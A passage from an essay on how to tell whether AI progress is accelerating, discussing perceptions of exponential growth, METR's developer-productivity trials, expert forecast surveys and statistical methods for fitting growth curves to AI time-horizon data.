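A doubled rate, moreover, is a one-time change. It says nothing about a rate that keeps rising, and still less about one whose growth is accelerating. Take a field in which the number of striking results doubles every year:

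| Year | Average results per week | Weeks with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% |
| 3 | 8 | 90% |

Growth here is exponential, with a constant doubling time of a year. But someone who noticed only the exceptional weeks would see them go from rare to normal within three years, and would find it hard to believe that the doubling time had not shortened.

By some counts, mathematics in 2026 is already well past the last row. In the summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* observed that "barely a day goes by" without news of AI in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* puts the number of long-standing problems solved with AI since September in the hundreds. Even if the total was only 200 by 20 November, that would average about 17 a week, though a large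 share came out on a single day in October. Five results in a week are therefore not unusual. The November week stood out because the problems were famous, and fame is even harder to measure than the number of results.

### Errors in the other direction

People can also underestimate the pace. When they extrapolate exponential growth by intuition, they usually guess far too low. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponential growth in numbers and graphs and asked them to continue the pattern. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

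Later research found the same bias outside the laboratory and had more success in correcting it. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast asked Americans about the coronavirus, which was then spreading exponentially. Participants tended to describe its growth as linear. In two further studies, warning participants about the bias improved their estimates.

This bias leads people to underestimate future progress, but it can also persuade them afterwards that progress has accelerated. Series A, for example, doubles every year from 100. Someone who expects each year's gain to repeat the next year predicts 300 for the second year, 600 for the third and 1,200 for the fourth. The true values are 400, 800 and 1,600, so the predictions fall short by 100, 200 and 400. The shortfall doubles every year although the growth rate never changes, so steady exponential growth would increasingly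 surprise someone who extrapolates linearly.

People also get used to advances. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the paper that it had been "a colossal shock" and that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. Six weeks later, people saw it as a step towards the full hypothesis. As expectations rise, a result has to be more impressive to make news, so the number of headlines could stay flat while the number of results climbs.

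Sober reporting can also mislead. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* corrected exaggerated accounts of Claude's partial result and said that the Riemann Hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The article was right about the state of the mathematics, but a reader who used it to judge how far away a solution was would have been badly surprised in November.

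### Comparing lifetimes

Comparing much longer periods avoids the noise of individual weeks. In *Singular Simplicity*, a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article against the idea of the singularity, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that his grandmother had lived through more technological change than he had. A woman born in 1890, for instance, might have grown up with horses and oil lamps and lived to see cars, antibiotics, television and a landing on the Moon. Someone born in the 1950s grew up with most of these, and the main new technologies they had seen by 2008 were computers, mobile phones and the internet.

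Unlike Bauschard, Nordmann includes an earlier period. If technological change had been accelerating throughout the twentieth century, as Kurzweil believed, the later life should have contained clearly more change, but it is far from obvious that it did.

"More change" has no unit, so the answer depends on what is measured. The grandmother probably saw more change in household life, but the grandson has seen far more in the computing power that a dollar buys. Nordmann also compared a completed life with one still in progress, and the same comparison today would include another eighteen years.

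A lifetime is also too long a period to reveal a recent change of pace. A quantity that grows by 3 per cent a year for fifty years ends up 4.4 times as large. One that grows by 2 per cent a year for 45 years and then by 10 per cent a year for five ends up only 3.9 times as large. A person who lived through the first case would have seen more total change, even though the growth rate in the second had recently risen fivefold.

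### What a single event can prove

One verified case proves that a capability exists, so since 21 November nobody can reasonably claim that AI cannot contribute to a first-rank proof. Alpöge chose the approach, and by his account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof therefore shows what an expert in number theory can achieve with Claude, but not what either would have achieved alone. The success rate of such attempts is also unclear, because companies rarely announce failures. The public learned of Claude's earlier, unsuccessful attempt on the hypothesis because it had yielded a publishable by-product. The proof also does not show that the skill extends to other work. According to Understanding AI, models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

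An event is stronger evidence of progress if people named it in advance as a milestone. Before November, a sceptic could suspect that companies were picking famous problems that suited AI. That suspicion largely does not apply to the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for three decades it was the one mathematical result that people had named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It still may not have been a good warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything one can test, including the improvement of AI itself, but a proof in number theory cannot confirm that.

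A milestone can also be evidence about pace if forecasters had predicted its date. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the hypothesis in 2035. They were wrong by about nine years, which suggests that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than they believed. Its progress may still have been steady, since people who underestimate exponential growth will make this mistake even without any acceleration. Other forecasts did better. In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, and that a few it solved might be "quite high-profile ones".

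## How to test an impression that progress is speeding up

Readers could check Tao's forecast because he made it publicly and gave it a rough date. Most people never record their impressions of progress, and few studies have compared them with measurements. The best of these studies are about programmers, who use AI every working day and ought to know whether it saves them time.

### What developers felt and what METR measured

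*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They had worked for an average of five years on their large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, at about two hours each. On the tasks with AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

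| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the work | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measurement | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, and the developers afterwards believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the whole confidence interval, from 2 to 39 per cent, indicates a slowdown, whereas everyone had expected a speedup.

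The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they were wrong about how much difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some also said that the work took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

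The slowdown may not apply elsewhere. The participants were experts working on code they knew well, in projects that averaged over a million lines, and Becker and colleagues think AI could have sped up work on small new projects. The models they used are also long out of date. But the gap of 39 percentage points between the speedup they believed they had and the slowdown that was measured is a reason to doubt anyone's feeling that they have become faster.

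Developers can also underestimate how much time a coding assistant saves them, as users of GitHub Copilot did in an experiment described in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026). Overestimates seem to be more common, though. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity were more positive than studies that used objective measures or statistical tests. Because the error varies in both size and direction, one cannot correct a self-report by subtracting a standard amount.

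### The tasks missing from the follow-up

A single trial cannot show acceleration, because it measures the effect of AI at only one time. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. This time, the original developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

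METR considers these figures unreliable because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true effect. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

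Task selection had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that felt too important or too daunting to do without AI. If others did the same, the first trial also understated AI's benefit, but its comparison of developers' beliefs about AI's effect with the measured effect still holds for the tasks they submitted.

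METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends collecting several kinds of evidence, including trials and staff surveys, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

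A survey by METR (2026) shows what such a series of self-reports might look like. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, 2 times for March 2026, and an expected 2.5 times for March 2027. By these figures, the multiplier grew by 54 per cent in the first year and was expected to grow by 25 per cent in the second, so even people who reported large gains did not expect those gains to accelerate.

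The true gains may well be smaller than respondents reported. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It hopes to survey the same people again to compare their forecast of 2.5 with what they later report.

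### Researchers on the pace of their own fields

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers whether their area progressed faster in the first or the second half of the time they had worked in it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 67 per cent chose the second half in 2016, 56 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2023. In those years, 10, 18 and 17 per cent chose the first half. They write that this suggests "that AI progress has accelerated" during these researchers' careers.

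People's impression that progress is speeding up does suggest acceleration, but they would give much the same answers under steady exponential growth. Series A, which doubles every year, gains 300 in its first two years and 1,200 in the next two. Detecting acceleration would require asking people about proportional gains, which few can judge from memory.

The periods compared are also short. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for only five years, according to an earlier version of the results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and so was comparing the last two and a half years with the two and a half before. Researchers also tend to move into areas that are starting to advance quickly, while those whose area has stalled may leave it and stop publishing at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample. If so, most respondents could report a speed-up even if AI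 as a whole had advanced steadily.

The share choosing the second half was also lower in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, than in 2016. The share measures how many researchers noticed a difference, not how large it was, so the drop does not mean that acceleration had weakened.

### Comparing discoveries in pairs

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012), by contrast, saw roughly linear progress in his own field, AI, and in others he knew, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He thought physics might have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He backed this up with a simple simulation but admitted he had not gathered any data. He later added a note saying that an article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen now provided some.

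Patrick Collison told Stripe's investors in 2026 that the world had entered the singularity. For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, he and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and choose the more important one. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Each decade's score was the chance that a discovery made in it would be judged more important than one from another decade.

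The physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, above those from later decades, although they rated the 1960s somewhat higher than the decades just before and after. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries were rated slightly higher than earlier ones. Since far more people worked in science at the end of the century than at the beginning, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each unit of effort was producing less.

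Asking physicists to pick the more important of two discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic background radiation, was better than surveying their general impressions, because each choice was definite and averaging over many pairs evened out individual tastes. But the physicists knew roughly when each discovery had been made. They had also learned the older ones from textbooks as the foundations of their subject, and recent discoveries have had less time to become foundations. The comparison stopped at the 1980s because the Nobel committee had so far honoured few later discoveries.

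The number of Nobel Prizes also doesn't grow with the number of important discoveries. There is one physics prize a year, for at most three people, so if the number of first-rate discoveries had doubled, the committee would have passed over more of them and the scores might not have changed. New fields such as computer science have no Nobel Prize. The results are therefore evidence against a rapid rise in the importance of the best work in three old fields, but they are little evidence about the total output of science.

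### Forecasts as dated impressions

Dated forecasts show how people's beliefs changed and sometimes whether they were right. The AI Impacts surveys also ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date moved two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 17 years earlier in little more than two years, which looks like acceleration.

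Other answers in the same surveys do not fit that reading. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 specific tasks with the 2016 survey, and for 15 of them the expected date had moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks together moved more than a decade earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. The forecast also depends heavily on the wording of the question. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, a difference of 56 years. That is almost three times as much as the forecast had moved in eight years.

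Each of these surveys also reached a different set of people. Only about 10 per cent of those invited in 2024 responded, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that partly avoided the change in respondents by returning to people who had answered in 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions.

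Forecasts from different groups are hard to compare. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it arrives this century. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2040 in late 2022 to October 2032 in July 2026. The panel and Metaculus use different definitions, and the gap between their forecasts is larger than the change on Metaculus over those almost four years.

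Even a single figure needs careful reading. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute first presented one result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected the wording after criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could be certain of that prediction without giving the scenario itself a 23 per cent chance.

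Hardly any of these forecasts concern acceleration itself. Cunningham and colleagues report an exception from August 2025, when experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power for AI, adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. That forecast is about the right quantity, but nobody can score it yet.

Researchers can already compare short-range forecasts with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

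| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
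| Americans naming technology as the main national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Many also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in the year, whereas Epoch AI calculates that it grew 4.8-fold.

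The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expected faster progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. When the group graded the scenario early in 2026, it found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace during 2025. Progress that year was therefore slower than this group expected but, on revenue, much faster than another group expected, so how surprising a year seems depends on the forecaster as well as the technology.

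AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. When AI 2027 was published, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and in August the group reported slightly earlier dates again. According to the title of its November update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". Some of this movement came from the group's assumptions. The December delay, for instance, came largely from the new model's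 lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

### When repeated surprise means acceleration

AI has repeatedly surprised people who work close to it. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math (2026)*, a survey that began among graduate students at MIT, opens by observing that AI is improving at proving theorems faster "than most of us were prepared for". In 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, AI helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

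When outcomes repeatedly exceed forecasts, progress may have accelerated, or the forecasts may simply have been too low from the start. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and triples every year, but a forecaster each year predicts that it will double from its current level. The forecasts for the first three years are 200, 600 and 1,800, and the outcomes are 300, 900 and 2,700. Every outcome exceeds its forecast by half, although the growth rate never changes.

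A simple rule, which predicts that the quantity will grow next year by the same percentage as last year, helps to separate the two explanations. Its predictions are correct when growth is steadily exponential and too low when growth accelerates. For series A, which doubles each year, all its predictions are correct. For series B, whose growth rate rises from 100 to 250 per cent, it predicts 400, 1,250 and 4,500 for the second, third and fourth years, but the true values are 500, 1,500 and 5,250. Someone surprised by a new figure can check whether it also exceeded the rule's prediction. If it did not, the person's expectations were at fault.

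Human forecasters rarely follow such a rule, so a test has to compare their errors over several years. In 2025 the revenue of the three AI companies was 1.9 times the median forecast. If the ratio stayed near 1.9 in later years, the forecasters would just be too cautious. A rising ratio would point to acceleration, unless the forecasters had become more cautious. The AI Futures Project has collected a second set of predictions in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which will allow a comparison for questions asked in both years.

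Another test is to check which way a group revises its forecasts. Forecasters who use all their evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, since they would already have accounted for any foreseeable change. A median date that moves earlier year after year therefore suggests that the group underreacts to evidence, which may happen even if the technology advances at a constant rate.

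### A test that anyone can run

Suppose a reader thinks that AI's contribution to mathematics is accelerating. The test would go as follows.

1. **Name the quantity and the period.** The reader takes a long list of open problems published before December 2023 and counts how many of them people solve each year with AI's help. A solution counts only if a proof checker has accepted it. Because the list is fixed, a famous problem cannot enter it merely by making news. The count has to cover at least three years.
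2. **Write down what each hypothesis predicts.** If the count is 50 in the first year and 100 in the second, constant yearly additions predict 150 in the third and steady exponential growth predicts 200. Acceleration predicts clearly more than 200, and the reader has to say in advance how much more. Chance alone could easily change a count of 50 by seven or so.
3. **Put a probability on the result.** Before an experiment on whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, 12 coauthors of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave their chances that an agent would write a paper good enough for the reviewers. Seven said 30 per cent or less, four said 40 to 60 per cent and one said 95 per cent. The reviewers rejected both papers, and nobody could afterwards claim to have expected this all along.
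4. **Apply the same counting rule to the earlier years.** The reader searches the same sources equally hard for each year, checks every result after the same delay and records how many teams tried.
5. **Have judges compare undated pairs.** The count treats a minor lemma and a great theorem alike. To find out whether the results have become more important, the reader draws 40 at random from the second year and 40 from the third, and pairs them. An assistant removes dates, names and any mention of the tools used. Mathematicians then choose the more important result in each pair, without ties, and no result appears twice.
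6. **Score the answers.** If the newer results are no more important than the older ones, each choice is like a coin toss, and the judges should choose the newer result about 20 times. The chance of at least *k* such choices is the sum of C(40, j) / 2^40 for all j from *k* to 40, where C(40, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs out of 40.

| Newer result chosen at least | Probability by chance |
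|---|---|
| 22 times | 32% |
| 24 times | 13% |
| 26 times | 4% |
| 28 times | 0.8% |
| 30 times | 0.1% |

Twenty-six choices for the newer result are fair evidence that the results became more important. The 4 per cent chance of reaching 26 when nothing has changed covers only an excess of newer choices, so a reader who would have been equally impressed by an excess of older ones would need to double it. If ten people ran this test in ten fields where nothing had changed, the chance that at least one of them would reach 26 would be about a third, so a single success picked from many attempts is weak evidence.

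A score below 26 does not refute the impression. Even if judges would prefer the newer result in 65 per cent of all possible pairs, a sample of 40 pairs would produce a score of 26 or more only a little over half the time. More pairs would help, but four people judging the same ten pairs do not give 40 independent answers, because they are likely to agree about the obvious cases.

A score of 26 does not establish acceleration either, because importance may have been rising all along. The reader therefore has to run the same comparison between the first year and the second, using second-year results that have not yet appeared in a pair. If the judges choose the newer result 26 times in this comparison too, importance has risen in both years and nothing suggests that the rise became faster. Scores of 20 in the earlier comparison and 30 in the later one would suggest acceleration, but scores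 of 22 and 26 would not, because chance often produces a difference of four.

The reader can also score the probability from the third step. A common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave acceleration an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if the test finds it and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. A reader whose average stays above 0.25 over many such tests would do better to ignore their sense of pace.

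### Where blinding fails

Removing the date from a result does not always hide its age. A mathematician will recognise a famous theorem and may be able to date a less familiar one from its vocabulary or methods. The researchers running the test can check for this by asking the judges, after each choice, which result they think is newer. If the judges are right in about half the pairs, as they would be by guessing, the blinding worked. If they are right in 35 of the 40, their choices may reflect their beliefs about progress rather than the results themselves.

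Even judges who cannot guess the dates may favour older work. Researchers have had time to find uses for a theorem from 2024, and a judge who has seen it in other papers will tend to rate it highly. The comparison would be fairer if judges rated each result using only what experts could have known within six months of it, though judges cannot entirely forget what happened later.

People in trials of tools usually know which tool they are using. METR could not hide from the developers in its trial whether they were allowed to use AI on a given task. Random assignment prevented them from choosing the easier tasks for AI, but their expectations of it may still have affected how they worked. A comparison between two models is easier to blind. A company could put an older and a newer model behind the same interface, assign one at random to each task and ask users to guess which they had. Users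 may still be able to tell the models apart by their speed and style.

Blinding does not work for the largest changes, because nobody can describe antibiotics, the Moon landing or the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without revealing when it happened. Comparisons of whole lifetimes, like Nordmann's, therefore need measures that do not depend on a judge's sense of importance, such as death rates, travel times or the price of light.

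## How much data it takes to tell acceleration from steady growth

Death rates and the price of light can be measured without relying on anyone's judgment, but every measurement still differs from the underlying trend by some amount. When the data points are few and widely scattered, very different histories can fit the same chart. Anyone who asks whether progress is accelerating has to choose among at least four such histories.

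| History | On a logarithmic scale | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One growth rate | A straight line | 2 (level and slope) |
| Structural break | Two straight lines that meet at a corner | 4 (level, two slopes and the date of the break) |
| Steadily rising growth rate | A curve that bends upwards | 3 (level, slope and bend) |
| Early S-curve | Almost straight, then flattening | 3 (ceiling, early growth rate and midpoint) |

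The choice of model matters most for forecasting. After a structural break, growth is exponential again but faster. A steadily rising rate means doubling times will keep shrinking, and an S-curve means growth will soon slow.

### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose a quantity doubles every 7 months until some date and every 4 months after that. In the first *t* months after the change, it doubles *t*/4 times, whereas it would have doubled *t*/7 times on the old trend. The gap is 3*t*/28 doublings, which reaches one doubling after about 9 months and two after about 19.

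Now suppose that a typical measurement misses the trend by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. A system measured nine months after the change is then no further above the old trend than many earlier systems were by chance. With this much scatter, single results can't reveal the change for most of a year.

It is easier to tell acceleration from steady growth with a series of results than with a single one, because chance errors partly cancel. Suppose results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, and an observer knows the old trend, the new growth rate and the date of the possible change. The observer has to decide only whether the change happened, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real change.

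| New measurement every | Measurements needed | Time since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 14 | 14 months |
| 2 months | 9 | 18 months |
| 3 months | 7 | 21 months |

Late measurements provide far more evidence than early ones. The gap between the two trends grows in proportion to time, and the evidence from each measurement grows with the square of the gap, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the time elapsed. If better measurement halved the scatter, monthly measurements would distinguish the two trends in 9 months instead of 14.

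Real observers need longer because they have to estimate the old trend from noisy data and don't know when it changed or by how much.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

A slowdown can be just as hard to detect. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, it lies below the exponential it started on by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is only 10 per cent. The gap reaches a factor of two at half the ceiling and a factor of four at three quarters. With the scatter assumed above, a single measurement therefore can't clearly reveal the ceiling until the quantity has reached at least half of it. Growing from half the ceiling to three quarters takes 1.6 of the original doubling times.

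Before then, nobody can usefully estimate where the ceiling lies. A ceiling ten times the present value lowers that value by 10 per cent compared with growth that has no ceiling, and a ceiling a thousand times the present value lowers it by 0.1 per cent. Measurements that are off by a factor of two are too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models released between 2019 and November 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so if the fit was right, time horizons would never exceed twice their fitted level on that date.

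The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. They minimised the error in the horizons themselves, so a few recent models with long horizons largely determined the fit. METR minimised the error in the logarithms, which gives a doubling the same weight in 2019 as in 2025. Ge and colleagues also tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to, and the next model released after their analysis deviated from it, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) recounts.

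Ge and colleagues also suggest that the base models improved along one S-curve, which passed its steepest point in November 2024, and that training models to reason before they answer started a second one. If each technology multiplies the effect of the other, overall growth can look exponential even while progress in both is slowing. The trend then lasts only as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time. They think continued exponential growth is also plausible and write that data alone cannot rule out either possibility.

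Forecasters in other fields have predicted too early that a trend would level off. Astral Codex Ten describes how solar forecasters predicted year after year that installation would level off, while it kept growing at the same rate, and how the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would flatten out. For a trend that nobody understands, the blog recommends Lindy's law, under which a process continues on average for about as long as it has already lasted. In the version it uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. If AI's current trend began seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 22 per cent.

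Lindy's law counts from the last time the trend changed. If the growth rate rose two years ago, the law implies a 50 per cent chance of another change within the next two years. Using the law therefore requires first deciding whether and when the trend changed.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared several shapes on equal terms. Moss fitted steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and a curve with a ceiling to METR's test results, then scored each on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores were nearly the same. The forecasts were not:

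| Shape | AI completes month-long tasks half the time | AI completes 125-year tasks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrow it as data come in. The range of dates for the singularity hardly changed from the prior, so METR's results contained almost no information about when it would occur.

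METR (2026) sees a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that can do everything would have an infinite time horizon. It adds that there is little data on exactly how such growth would proceed. This argument for acceleration is based on what the measure means, and the trend does not yet confirm it.

### How an analysis can produce an acceleration

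Steady growth is a special case of the more complicated histories. A broken line with two equal slopes is a straight line, as is a curve with no bend, and an S-curve with a distant enough ceiling is arbitrarily close to one. The best fit of any of these shapes is therefore never worse than the best straight line, and with noisy data it is almost always slightly better. A better fit is evidence of acceleration only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

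Penalised model comparison makes each extra parameter pay for itself. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, calculates

n · ln(S/n) + k · ln n

for each shape and prefers the lowest score. Here *n* is the number of points, *S* is the sum of the squared errors and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. With 15 points, a third parameter has to reduce *S* by about 17 per cent, and a third and fourth together have to reduce it by about 30 per cent. A penalty cannot repair an unfair measure of error, though. The logistic curve of Ge and colleagues reduced the reported error by more than 90 per cent and would have passed easily.

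Break dates need a stricter test, because analysts usually choose them after looking at the chart. Moss, for instance, would have tried a break around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, partly because a bend there looked better on METR's graph. If an analyst tests ten dates in a perfectly steady series, and each test is independent with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one date will look significant. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

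An analyst can correct for searching for the best break by repeating the search on artificial data. The analyst generates a thousand series with a constant growth rate and realistic scatter, finds the best break in each, and accepts the real break only if it improves the fit more than 95 per cent of the artificial ones do. This correction is unnecessary if the date was chosen beforehand for a reason independent of the data. In 2024, for example, an analyst could have chosen the release of o1 as the date to test.

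Testing several series and reporting only the most striking one raises the chance of a false alarm. With five series, a significance threshold of 1 per cent for each keeps the overall chance near 5 per cent, provided that the analyst counts every series tested, including those not reported.

A chart of record-holders can rise just because companies release more models. Suppose AI makes no progress and each model's score differs from the true level by chance, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best of five models will score 1.2 doublings above the true level on average, and the best of twenty will score 1.9 above it. If companies release twenty models a year instead of five, the record will therefore rise by 0.7 doublings on average. An analyst can avoid this distortion by fitting the trend to all models, or by comparing the best of the same number of models from each year.

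Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale can also represent different amounts of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down.

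METR's method happens to largely avoid this distortion. It assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results almost matched horizons calculated on METR's assumption. They suggest that METR's chart may be tracking ability rather than the length of task that AI can complete. The evidence for acceleration can also depend on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that faster-than-exponential growth is poorly supported on METR's measure but better supported on one that compares AI's reliability with that of people on the same tasks.

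Holding data back guards against several of these errors, as long as the held-back data resemble what one wants to predict. METR had sorted its tasks into 79 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their formulas to four fifths of the families and scored them on the rest. If they had held back single tasks instead, near-copies would have remained in the data used for fitting, and the formulas would have seemed to predict better than they do. To test a forecast of acceleration, the analyst has to hold back the most recent models, because filling a gap in the middle of a series doesn't test a forecast. Moss's shapes could therefore score alike on missing results and still give forecasts that differ by years.

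But holding back recent models leaves the analyst with even fewer points to fit, and an analyst who has already seen those models may choose a curve that matches them. It is safer to state the rules in advance, as in the test with open problems, and then check the curve against the next ten models released.

### A singularity date to the millisecond

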